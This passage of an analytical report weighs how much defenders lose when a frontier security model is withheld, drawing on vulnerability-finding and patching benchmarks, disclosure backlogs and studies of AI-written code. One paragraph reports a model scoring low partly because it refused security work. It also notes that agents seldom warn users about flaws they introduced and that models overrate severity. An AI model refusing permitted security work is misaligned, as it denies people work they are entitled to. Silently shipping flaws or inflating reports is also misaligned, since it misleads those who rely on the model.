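AISLE and Vidoc Security sell systems that work with any model, so they gain if customers believe that the system matters more than the model, while Anthropic gains if customers believe the opposite. Critics on a public forum argued that Fort had done most of the searching himself through the hints he gave. Fort replied that AISLE's full product had found six vulnerabilities in curl, in code that Mythos Preview had already scanned. One critic attributed this to AISLE's months of repeated scanning. Fort denied it, saying that each system had had one attempt.

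### One confirmed vulnerability in curl

*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a Mythos Preview scan of curl's 178,000 lines. Stenberg had accepted an offer of access to the model but never received it, and someone else ran the scan for him. The scan report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the curl team confirmed only one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms about behaviour that curl documents, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, with hardly any mistakes.

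Stenberg compared this with earlier AI tools, which had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. He saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was significantly better at finding problems, though he noted that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find.

Later numbers weaken a common explanation for the result, that curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world and had little left to find. By the middle of the year, Stenberg expected about thirty published vulnerabilities for 2026. He reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team had confirmed 81 by November. Some of the later ones may be in new code, and some researchers may have used newer models, but it seems likely that dozens of flaws were already in curl when Mythos Preview scanned it and found one. The comparison shows that one pass by a very strong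 model can miss most of the flaws. It doesn't show that Mythos Preview was no better for the same effort, because it sets a single scan against hundreds of reports from people trying different tools and prompts.

In November, curl's maintainers also received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from Anthropic's scanning service, which runs on an unnamed model. They confirmed five, all of low severity, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that the other four were not bugs. The service was good at finding errors but poor at judging whether they mattered for security, although curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability.

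Mythos Preview also overrated severity in Anthropic's wider results. Outside experts, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, checked 1,752 findings in open-source code that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real but only 62.4% to be that serious. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings in Anthropic's public ledger and found a bigger gap. Claude rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also questions a similar figure from Anthropic, a true-positive rate of 91.4%, because the ledger shows more findings withdrawn or duplicated (247) than fixed (202). But those 247 are only 9% of the ledger's 2,736 entries, and most of the others are still open, so the counts can't yet show that the rate is wrong.

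Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, says in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that it is "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and he finds something "fishy" in Anthropic's data. He is right that Anthropic has released too little for outsiders to check. But he offers no comparison of his own, and a lack of data can't establish that two models are equally good.

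### Head-to-head tests from the autumn

Newer studies hold more conditions constant. In their main experiment, Galea Curmi and Wilde ran 24 combinations of model and software in one harness on a production program whose flaws were not yet public, so the models could not have memorised them. The combinations found 265 confirmed flaws in total, and the most productive one found 60.4% of them in two runs. The strongest models raised few false alarms, but some other models found about as many flaws at a tenth of the cost.

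Only 14.3% of the flaws, or about 38, came from a single model. Even if the most productive combination had found all 38, they would make up 24% of the roughly 160 flaws it found, so g is at most 24% for a team that can run all the other models together. Most teams won't run that many models, so their g will be higher. The ceiling also holds only for models like those in the study, since a model a generation ahead could find flaws that none of them found.

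*Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) found more uneven results for business-logic flaws, where the code runs as written but lets somebody do something they shouldn't, such as open another user's files. Six systems together found 63 of 132 such flaws, and a single system accounted for 20 of those 63.

The best evidence on everyday code changes comes from *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers traced 265 known flaws in nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL, back to the changes that introduced them. Each model received the change, its description and the rest of the code, and had to explain what was wrong. A model got no credit for pointing at the right line if its explanation was wrong.

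The eight models caught between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 were statistically tied at about three in four, so a reviewer would have lost little if any one of them had been withheld, as long as another was available. The weaker four did about as well on easy flaws, where all but one model caught at least nine in ten. On hard flaws, the top four caught about half and the others at most a fifth. If the stronger models caught every hard flaw that the weaker ones did, g is at least 0.6 for hard flaws. It would be higher if the weaker models caught some that the stronger ones missed.

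The harness also affected these scores. Anthropic's harness raised one model's score by 7.7 percentage points, and OpenAI's security plugin lowered another's by 8.3 points, mostly because the model then reported nothing. A judge based on Opus 5.5 graded the answers, including those from Opus 5.5 itself, but a second model agreed with 96.9% of its verdicts.

This kind of review is already routine in some projects. Stenberg writes that curl's AI reviewers regularly catch problems before new code goes in, and Mozilla planned to scan each change to Firefox as it arrives. If a stronger model is delayed, new flaws that slip through review reach users with the next release, whereas a later scan can still find flaws in old code.

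Benchmarks of this sort can understate a model's skill. *SWE-Test* (2026) points out that a model gets no credit for finding a real flaw that is missing from the benchmark's list. A model may also score low because it is cautious. In *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored more than four times as high as GPT-5, but even the small GPT-5 Mini scored about twice as high as GPT-5. The study suggests that GPT-5 scored low partly because it was more reluctant to do security work. Some of the apparent gain in skill between generations may therefore come from a model refusing less.

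### A range for the gain

The direct way to measure g would be to take a random sample of the flaws that Mythos Preview found and run the next-best model on the same code, with the same harness and budget. Nobody has published such a test. The closest is a benchmark of six Mythos-linked bugs, where GPT-5.5 succeeded on two, which would make g about 0.67.

For a defender with a good harness and a rival model of the same generation, the autumn results suggest a g of roughly 0 to 0.3. A g of about 0.5 to 0.7 is more plausible if the withheld model is well ahead of everything else on sale, as Mythos Preview may have been in April, or if the defender can only fall back on a much weaker model. Values around 0.9 come from comparisons in which the tools and the amount of searching changed along with the model. These ranges are judgements rather than measurements, and a model's g can fall from large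 to small within a few months as other companies catch up.

The gain is small for simple mistakes such as FreeBSD's missing length check. It is largest for flaws that involve several distant parts of a program, unusual arithmetic, or a rule that isn't written in the code. In wolfSSL, for example, the public model that came closest found where a check was missing but misidentified the problem as one of length. The library was actually accepting unsuitable algorithms for a given key, which let an attacker forge certificates. In the test by Simecek and colleagues, the flaws that every model missed were mostly in C infrastructure code, where such mistakes can be especially hard to see.

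There is much less evidence about specialised software. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that models do best on code resembling their training data, such as browsers and popular open-source projects, and probably do worse on industrial controls, medical devices and old banking systems. If so, the organisations that run such systems lose less when a model is withheld, because it would have helped them less.

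## From a reported flaw to an installed patch

Finding a flaw protects the people who run the software only once they install a fix. Someone first has to verify the finding by reproducing the fault, judging how serious it is and checking whether anyone has already reported it. The maintainers then receive a private report, work out the cause, write a patch, test it on the systems and settings they support, and release it.

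A stronger model speeds up some of these steps a lot and others hardly at all. It can build a working demonstration of the flaw, which makes verification quick, and it can draft a patch and a test for it. But a volunteer maintainer still has to decide whether the patch suits the project, and a hospital still has to restart its servers. If the later steps are now the bottleneck, as Sistany argued, defenders should lose more from going without a better patch-writer than from going without a better flaw-finder.

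### Where Anthropic's open-source reports got stuck

The best public record of such a queue comes from Anthropic's scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026, according to Anthropic, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers had checked only 1,752 of the 6,202. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

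Anthropic also keeps a dashboard that covers flaws of every severity. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted its counts for May. Garrity, of the security-data company VulnCheck, gave some of the counts for early September, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| Date | Suspected flaws | Reported to maintainers | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
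| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | not given | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month over the whole period. Maintainers patched roughly 100 a month, both before and after early September. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 reported flaws still unpatched in November, even if no more reports arrived.

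Patches have held steady at 100 a month while the reports pile up, as one would expect if maintainers' time is the limit. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. They also have to review reports from other sources. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), in *Project Glasswing: AI Discovery Outpaces Open Source Patching Capacity*, notes that curl closed its public bug bounty after AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers, and warns that good reports may wait longer because they arrive among bad ones.

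If Anthropic had lost its flaw-finder in November for six weeks, the number of patches in those weeks would hardly have changed, because maintainers would still have had thousands of reports to work through. But a project with no backlog could have fixed a new flaw at once, and the total across 680 projects doesn't show how many had none. Maintainers would also have moved a very dangerous flaw to the front of the queue, so a finder that turns up worse flaws is valuable even when there are already too many reports.

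Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May: most reports were recent, it was probably missing some patches, and maintainers were overloaded. The November figures limit how much the first reason can explain. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, only 39% of those flaws would have had a recorded patch more than five months later. The true share is probably lower, since some patches must have been for later reports. However, duplicates could make it somewhat higher than the recorded share, because Anthropic later found many among its reports and stopped counting them.

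This also casts some doubt on another figure from May, that a high or critical flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. The average presumably covers only flaws maintainers had already fixed, which in May were 75 out of 530. The hard cases were still open, so they could not yet raise the average.

### The disclosure window and VulnCheck's audit

By convention, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately and publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes first. The delay gives maintainers time to fix the code and users time to install the fix. It also means that flaws enter the public record months after they are found, and that if a maintainer misses the deadline, the details may be published before the flaw is fixed.

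Anthropic is about to shorten this window. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of disclosing high and critical flaws after 30 days and others after 45, or when a patch is released if that is earlier. Maintainers who are making progress can get 14 more days, and Anthropic will generally withhold full technical details for 30 days after a patch. If maintainers keep fixing flaws at the 2026 rate, many will miss these deadlines. Six weeks without help in writing patches would then matter more than under the old policy, because six weeks is longer than the 30-day window for a critical flaw.

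Undercounting is harder to judge because some maintainers fix a flaw without publishing an advisory (a public notice about it), and Anthropic then depends on Claude to spot the change in the code. Garrity also found that in early September, Anthropic's public ledger marked 202 fixes, less than half of the 421 patches on its dashboard. Garrity suspected that the ledger had been made with AI help and that nobody had reviewed it properly.

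An out-of-date ledger seems at least as likely. Anthropic had updated it in bulk only twice, and by 2 November it had grown from 2,736 entries to 7,349. The discrepancy is a good reason to treat both counts as approximate, but it barely affects the main result. Maintainers had fixed 0.8% of the 26,153 findings by one count and 1.6% by the other. Both percentages make the fix rate look too low, because the 26,153 were "candidates", which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspicion that Claude produced before anyone checked it.

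Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In June, VulnCheck had described a similar case in OpenSSL, where AISLE supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. These fixes did not depend on Anthropic's model, so they are evidence for a smaller g. They also show that someone else can find a flaw while it waits in Anthropic's queue. In these cases the other finder wanted to repair the flaw, but an attacker could have found it in the same weeks.

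The gap between Claude's severity ratings and the maintainers' also affects repair. A maintainer who trusts an inflated rating spends scarce hours on the wrong flaw, and a maintainer who no longer trusts the ratings may delay fixing a serious one. But the maintainers' ratings mostly come from published advisories, so the comparison leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed yet. In the formula, overrating severity lowers v, the value of the protection, and leaves c unchanged.

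### Sending the patch with the report

One way to spare maintainers work is to do more of it before contacting them. In June, OpenAI and the security consultancy Trail of Bits started a programme to do this. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes engineers working full-time on 19 open-source projects with GPT-5.5-Cyber and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a human engineer reviews every finding before a maintainer sees it, because raw AI reports would only add to small teams' backlogs.

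Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counts 64 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that maintainers can review and merge. Maintainers had merged 37 of them (58%). The company had also filed 51 issues, which describe a problem, and 19 of those (37%) had closed with a fix. This suggests that maintainers act faster on ready-made changes than on reports, although some of the merged changes added tests, tools or features rather than repairing a vulnerability.

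Both shares are much higher than the 6% that Anthropic's reports had reached in May. Including a patch with the report can't fully explain the difference, since Anthropic's policy is also to include a candidate patch when its tools produce one. The projects in Patch the Planet had chosen to join, and they had engineers available to help complete a change. This kind of help would also be available during a delay, with the engineers using whatever model they still had access to.

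The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, shows that a large project can fix many more flaws than it used to. TechSpot (2026) reports that each release now fixes nearly 2,000 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, after several years at about 500. Models from several developers, including GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, contributed to the surge in reports behind this increase, so the kernel's maintainers would have been busy even without any one of these models.

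In November, OpenAI reported more flaws. Its automated system, using a new model called GPT-6 Cyber, identified 1,724 kernel flaws and exploited 948 of them to gain administrator-level access, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). Each of the 948 let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take control of it. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* puts the cost of the run at $1.2 million and says the system also generated patches for the 948. That comes to about $1,270 to find, exploit and draft a patch for each of them.

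OpenAI writes that maintainers are moving quickly on these flaws, but each of the 948 generated patches is only a proposal until a kernel maintainer accepts it. OpenAI carried out the run itself, and a developer that withholds a model from everyone outside can still use it to repair other people's software. How much of the defenders' loss this recovers depends on how much the developer is willing to spend and on whether it sends maintainers patches or just more reports.

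### Firms that repair their own code

A company that finds a flaw in its own code doesn't have to file a private report, observe a disclosure window or wait for someone else to reply. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a business customer's code and can propose fixes. In the first three weeks, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 100 a day. Open-source maintainers were patching the flaws that Anthropic reported at a rate of about three a day.

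Anthropic attributes most of the difference to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually need volunteers and coordinated disclosure. That is plausible, but Anthropic hasn't published how many companies took part or how serious their flaws were. The same total could come from a thousand companies with two easy flaws each or from a few companies with hundreds of hard ones.

The 2,100 patches show how much a defender that controls its own code can gain from using AI at all, not how much defenders lose when a model is withheld. Opus 4.7 was already on general sale, so withholding Mythos Preview prevented none of these patches. For companies that had never scanned their code, the gain from starting to use AI was probably much larger than the gain from moving from Opus 4.7 to Mythos Preview.

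Palo Alto Networks, a security company and Glasswing partner, did have the withheld model, and one of its releases contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Nobody has published how many of those patches needed Mythos Preview. For a model well ahead of its rivals, a g of 0.5 is at the low end of the range. If g was 0.5 and AI accounted for all the extra patches, public models would still have brought the release to about three times its usual size.

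Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that many Glasswing partners also use Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new software before release. They would lose help with both tasks if the model were withheld, though nobody has compared the patches it writes for them with those from a public model.

OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes this kind of work in more detail, covering an internal sprint across more than 100 service areas. OpenAI called on over 250 people and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Codex wrote all the patches. Agents reproduced 19.5% of the findings in a running system, and after that check the false-positive rate was 0.81%. OpenAI also identified 37% of findings as duplicates, and it stopped sending findings to teams until it got better at removing the duplicates.

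Some of the obstacles had little to do with the model's skill. Agents could not test a finding until someone had set up a copy of the service with the right software and settings, and when a flaw did not reproduce, it took work to find out whether the test had run properly. Later checks also found that some patches engineers had merged were not yet running on OpenAI's machines. So even a company with its own frontier models and the authority to change all the code involved can have servers that remain unprotected after a fix is merged.

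### How often an AI-written patch is right

OpenAI had to roll back only 0.53% of its fixes, but some of the others may not have fully closed the flaw. A rollback usually means that someone noticed a fix breaking something. If a fix blocks one route to a flaw and leaves another open, the service keeps running normally and nobody has a reason to roll it back.

Tests that look for such failures give much worse results. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports on 6,080 patches that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for six recent flaws. Only 26.0% fixed the flaw cleanly. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed how the program behaved, for example by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% left the flaw open, introduced a new one, or did both.

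1Password chose flaws that needed changes in several parts of the code, so models should do better on the average flaw. It also gave the models wrong information in some runs, as a hurried developer might. The share of clean fixes rose to 31% when the information was carefully checked and fell to 15% when it was wrong about the cause or the fix. Critics replied that the test's cost limits and default settings had held the models back. 1Password accepts that this is possible and suggests testing whether stronger checks would change the outcome.

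One of the six flaws was in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications. Spring AI passed user input to a component that could run it as code. Both models often tried to fix this by filtering out certain dangerous characters. The filter stops the reported attack, but an attacker who finds a different string may still get through. A proper fix would have replaced the component with a restricted one.

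Each attempt at a patch, including the model's own checks, cost between $2 and $3. At a 26% success rate, each clean patch costs roughly $8 to $11 in model use. Picking out the clean patch costs more, because it takes somebody who understands the program.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) is more useful for estimating a capability gain because it compares models of different generations. Le, Shi and Xing gave three Claude models the same tools and the same 112 old bugs from 84 projects. They checked whether each patch stopped the known crash, and then whether it passed the tests the project's developers had written for the real fix.

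A bug in the programming language PHP shows why they needed both checks. Its range function, which produces a list of values between two limits, crashed when one limit was a number and the other an empty list. A patch can stop the crash by rejecting any mixture of types. But PHP is supposed to accept a mixture of a number and text such as '0', so this patch would break working programs. It passes the crash test and PHP's older tests but fails the developers' new one.

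| Model | Stops the known crash | Passes the developers' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% |

Even with Opus 4.7, about a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed the developers' tests. A patch that fails these tests may still close the security hole, but it leaves the maintainer with more work to do.

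Based on the developers' tests, withholding Opus 4.7 would give a g of about 0.21 for patch-writing if Sonnet 4.5 were the next-best model, and about 0.28 if Sonnet 4.0 were. These figures assume that the stronger model solves everything the weaker one does. They may also overstate the progress between models, because the bugs were public and a newer model may have seen more of the real fixes in training. But nobody has run this test on Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Cyber, and either might be further ahead.

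A g of 0.2 or 0.3 is no larger than the estimate for flaw-finding with a rival model of the same generation, but it applies at the step where work is piling up. Suppose that maintainers review AI-written drafts for a fixed number of hours and that every draft takes equally long. Moving from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.7 would then give them 26% more good patches. At 100 patches a month, they would lose about 39 patches to a six-week delay, and almost none from lacking a better flaw-finder. The 39 is probably too high, since many maintainers write their own patches, but a small gain at the backlogged step can still outweigh a large gain at an earlier one.

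Better bug reports can make up for some of a weaker model's failures at writing patches. When Le and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.0 a short program that triggered the bug, the share of its patches for Go software that stopped the crash rose from 69.4% to 95.2%. The share that passed the developers' tests rose much less, from 41.9% to 48.4%. For C and C++ software, the trigger was usually an unreadable data file, and including it changed neither share. A readable trigger therefore helps a model stop the crash, but is much less help in working out what the developers wanted the program to do.

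### Estimates of the conversion rate

For open-source software, the first part of c comes from the November dashboard, which shows that maintainers had patched 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, or 12%. The other numbers here are assumptions: 90% of patches close the flaw completely, since a person has usually reviewed them, and half of the affected machines have the patch installed. For a company repairing a service that it runs itself, the assumptions are that it patches 80% of confirmed flaws and installs the fix on 95% of its machines.

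| | Open-source reports | A company's own service |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws patched | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Patches that close the flaw | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Machines with the patch installed | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| c | 0.05 | 0.68 |

The open-source figure will rise as maintainers work through old reports. With the 39% upper limit for reports from before 22 May, c would be 0.18. A firm that fixes its own product but depends on customers to install the update falls in between, with a c of 0.36 if half of them install it.

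All these figures start from reported or confirmed flaws, and they would be much smaller if they started from every flaw the model suspects. For open source, c drops below 0.01, because reviewers have not looked at most of the 37,966 candidates. For a company that reproduces only 19.5% of its findings, as OpenAI did, c drops to about 0.13.

In the first case of the earlier worked example, where both sides had poor substitutes, the attackers' loss was 9 and the defenders' was 2.34, using an invented c of 0.2. With a c of 0.05, the defenders' loss falls to about 0.6. Even that is too high for projects with a long queue, where an extra finding leads to almost no extra patches. With a c of 0.68, the defenders' loss rises to 8, and the delay is only just worthwhile. These figures assume slow adoption, with an E of 0.39. A company that would have used the model on its own code from the first day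 has an E of 1.5. With the same c of 0.68, it would lose about 31, more than three times the attackers' loss.

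## Safer new code and the rebuilding of old code

Preventing a flaw saves the work of reporting and patching it. People who program with AI prevent fewer flaws when a developer withholds a stronger model, because they keep shipping code written with a weaker one during the delay. The extra flaws stay in the software after the delay ends, until somebody finds and removes them.

extra flaws = code written during the delay × difference in flaw rate

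Suppose, with invented numbers, that the affected programmers ship 10 million lines of code in six weeks. The next-best model leaves 0.6 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, and the withheld model would have left 0.5, so the delay adds 1,000 vulnerabilities. If people fix 2% of the remaining vulnerabilities each month, about 78% are still there after a year and 30% after five years. Each lasts 50 months on average, so together they add 50,000 months of exposure. Finding 1,000 old vulnerabilities six weeks late adds only 1,500 months.

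The estimate of 50 months may well be too high. Once the stronger model comes out, its users can scan the new code along with the old. If that raises the monthly repair rate to 10%, the average life falls to ten months and the total to 10,000. But somebody has to run the scans and make the repairs, and many open-source maintainers already have more reports than they can handle.

Coding agents can also spread flaws already present in a codebase. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed code from real C and C++ projects where there had once been a memory flaw, and asked AI agents to write the missing code. Similar code elsewhere in the project was safe in one version of each task and flawed in the other. On average, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was flawed. GPT-5.6 Sol's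 share fell from 91% to 42%. The effect was much smaller for web applications that merely sat next to flawed ones, with a drop of 3.4 points compared with having no neighbouring applications.

An extra flaw caused by the delay can therefore be copied into later code, though the experiment covered only one round of coding, so it doesn't measure how far the copying goes. The experiment is also some evidence against the value of a stronger model, because the two newest models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, copied old flaws too.

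### Do stronger models write safer code?

Models sometimes differ in how securely they write the same program. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turns 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 programming tasks whose instructions never mention security. Hidden tests check whether the code works and whether it resists attack. In one task, the agent rebuilds a Java service that reads settings from uploaded files. The usual Java tool for this file format lets the file choose which objects the program creates, which an attacker can abuse. Kimi K3 used the tool with its default settings, passed all 14 functional tests and failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted version of the tool and passed all the tests.

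Across the whole benchmark, the six models wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. Fable 5 wrote code that was both working and secure for 25.1% of tasks, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 24.7%. On this evidence, someone who lost access to Fable 5 could have switched to GPT-5.6 Sol with almost no loss.

The gap is wider between one generation of models and the next. *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) describes a test run by Endor Labs, which sells security tools for AI-written code. The test is based on 200 tasks from 108 Python projects. In each task, an agent must write a replacement for removed code that once contained a vulnerability. The agent is told to follow good security practice, but not what the flaw was.

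People mostly ship code that works, so the table shows the share of working code that fails the security tests. The shares are calculated from scores in Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026), Compagna's *Claude Fable 5, take two* (2026) and Haynes's *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (2026).

| Weaker → stronger model | Agent software | Insecure share, weaker | Insecure share, stronger |
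|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 → Fable 5 | Cursor | 73% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 → Fable 5 | Claude Code | 80% | 68% |
| Fable 5 → Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 68% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 70% | 59% |

In all four comparisons, the stronger model cuts the insecure share by about a sixth, which is why the invented example uses 0.5 and 0.6. The shares are far higher than they would be for ordinary code, because every task concerns a place where somebody once made a security mistake. The scores also come from fewer than 200 tasks, and they shift when the scoring changes. Between April and June, Endor Labs' secure score for the same March run of GPT-5.4 rose from 17.3% to 21.8%.

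As with flaw-finding, a rival of the same generation makes up for most of what is lost when a model is withheld. The share of insecure code was 57% for Fable 5.1, 59% for GPT-6 Astra and 56% for Claude Opus 5, an older Anthropic model.

In this test, secure scores have recently improved faster than functional scores. The best secure score rose from 24.0% in June to 37.4% in September, when Compagna (2026) reported the result in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*. The best functional score rose only from 84.9% to 87.2%, but had less room to rise.

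Veracode, another security company, finds hardly any progress. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average security pass rate of 55% for the first edition, and *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) gives 56% for July. The test, described in *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), consists of 80 short tasks. In each, a model completes a function from a comment that doesn't mention security, and a scanning tool checks the code for one of four kinds of flaw.

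Models now avoid two of these kinds most of the time, with pass rates of 83% for database injection and 87% for weak encryption. They usually fail on the other two, with pass rates of 15% for cross-site scripting, where an attacker gets a script into someone else's web page, and 12% for log injection, where an attacker forges entries in a program's records. A model that always passed on the first two and always failed on the last two would score 50%, so we can't infer much about other kinds of flaw from an average near that level. The average also includes many models besides the strongest, but the best scores haven't risen either. GPT-5.5 led in July with 68%, and in the spring Veracode had reported 70% to 72% for the GPT-5 series with extended reasoning.

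Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) take a longer view in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, which helps to reconcile these results. They ran 32 models from seven families on 119 small tasks, 100 times each, and tested the programs with attack inputs. In every family, the newest main model wrote more code that was both working and secure than the first one did. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of working programs that were insecure fell from about 44% to 30%. Working programs rose from 69% to 94% of all programs, while those that worked but were insecure hardly changed, at about 31% and 28% of the total.

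The improvement was uneven. OpenAI's large improvement came with GPT-5, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not narrow the gap further. Some new models also made mistakes that older ones had avoided. In one task, earlier models wrote code that searched a text for the exact words a user typed. Code from the newest main models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated those words as a search pattern, so an attacker could enter a pattern that keeps the computer busy for a very long time. For code like this, the difference in flaw rate is negative, so a delay would prevent flaws.

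### What a reminder or a second look adds

Programmers who can't get a stronger model can ask the one they have to be careful. Wu and colleagues reran four models with one extra sentence asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of tasks with working, secure code changed as follows:

| Model | Without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
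| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

For three of the four models, adding the sentence asking for secure code helped more than switching models did without it. The sentence also widened the gap between the best and worst models from about 7 points to 27. A programmer who has never asked for secure code can therefore gain more by asking than by getting a better model. A programmer who already asks may lose more than one who doesn't when a strong model is unavailable.

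More detailed instructions can make a model's code more secure but less likely to work. BaxBench tests whether a model can build the server side of a web application that works and withstands real attacks. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) compares runs with and without automatically supplied security requirements. In one set of 28 scenarios, an agent without the requirements produced 23 working applications, of which 16 were secure. With them, it produced 18, of which 15 were secure. The share of working applications that were secure rose from 70% to 83%, but their number fell by one. A prompt written to match the tests did better, with 20 of 22 working applications secure, but programmers don't know in advance which attacks they will face.

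A separate review step looks more promising. When Sun and colleagues asked three agents to review flawed code they had just written, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases. GLM 5.3 did so in 69.7%, compared with 64.2% for Opus 5.5 and 75.8% for GPT-6 Astra, so this skill didn't depend on one particular model. Without being asked, the agents rarely warned the user about the flaws, and for each of the five models tested, the final message did so in at most 11.8% of cases.

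If such a review caught 70% of flaws and programmers repaired everything it caught, the weaker model in the invented example would leave 0.18 flaws per 1,000 lines, far fewer than the 0.5 left by the stronger model without a review. If both models' code were reviewed, the six-week delay would add 300 flaws instead of 1,000. These estimates are optimistic because the researchers asked for reviews only of code that contained the flaw. Programmers would soon stop reading an agent's reviews if it also raised many false alarms on good code.

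### More code, less inspection

A better model can lower the flaw rate and still leave more flaws in total, because people use it to write more code. If the flaw rate falls by a sixth, 20% more code is enough to cancel the gain.

Something similar happens in Endor Labs' test, even though the number of tasks is fixed. Fable 5 produced 108 pieces of working code, 73 of them insecure, and Fable 5.1 produced 156, 89 of them insecure. The newer model's working code was less often insecure, but because it finished more tasks, it also produced more insecure code that somebody might ship. In practice, a person would often have finished the tasks Fable 5 failed, by hand or with another attempt, and made some mistakes too, so the real increase would be smaller.

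As code gets cheaper to produce, checking it gets harder. Haynes calculates that Fable 5.1 cost about $10 in computing for each secure result, against $19 for Opus 5. But someone has to check all 156 working pieces to find out which are secure. Assuming each check takes half an hour and reviewers cost $100 an hour, that comes to $7,800 of human work for a run that cost $672. A team with a fixed number of reviewers has to ship less code than the model can write or check a smaller share of it.

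Plenty of evidence shows that AI writes a growing amount of code. Veracode estimates that it writes about half of all committed code in organisations that have adopted the tools, and Sun and colleagues cite Google's figure of 75% of its new code. Anthropic found that the proportion of GitHub projects using coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. These figures measure the overall spread of AI coding, but the effect of a delay depends on how much more code people would ship with the new model than with the last one. An extra 20% within six weeks seems like a lot.

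Counting published vulnerabilities in AI-written code would be a more direct check, but it would be slow because a flaw is published only after someone finds it. Wu and colleagues mention reports of agent-written code with broken logins or unprotected access keys, some of which attackers exploited. These cases confirm that the flaws reach real users, but we can't tell from them whether a better model would raise or lower the total number of flaws.

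Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security, writes in its *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that "the weaker the models, the faster the technical debt pile grows." Technical debt is the shortcuts and mistakes in software that someone will have to fix later. She was objecting to the filter that sends some coding requests from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, and she gives no data.

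Endor Labs tested those two models, and the results support her. Opus 4.8 produced more insecure working code than Fable 5 with both kinds of agent software, 98 pieces against 78 in Cursor and 106 against 73 in Claude Code. Part of the difference, especially in Claude Code, is because Fable 5 finished fewer tasks. So she is probably right that a weaker model adds more security flaws to the same amount of code, by about a fifth. It is much less certain that the total amount of insecure code grows faster, since that depends on how much code people write and whether they check it. A review step could also reduce flaws by several times the difference between the models.

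### Rebuilding old code

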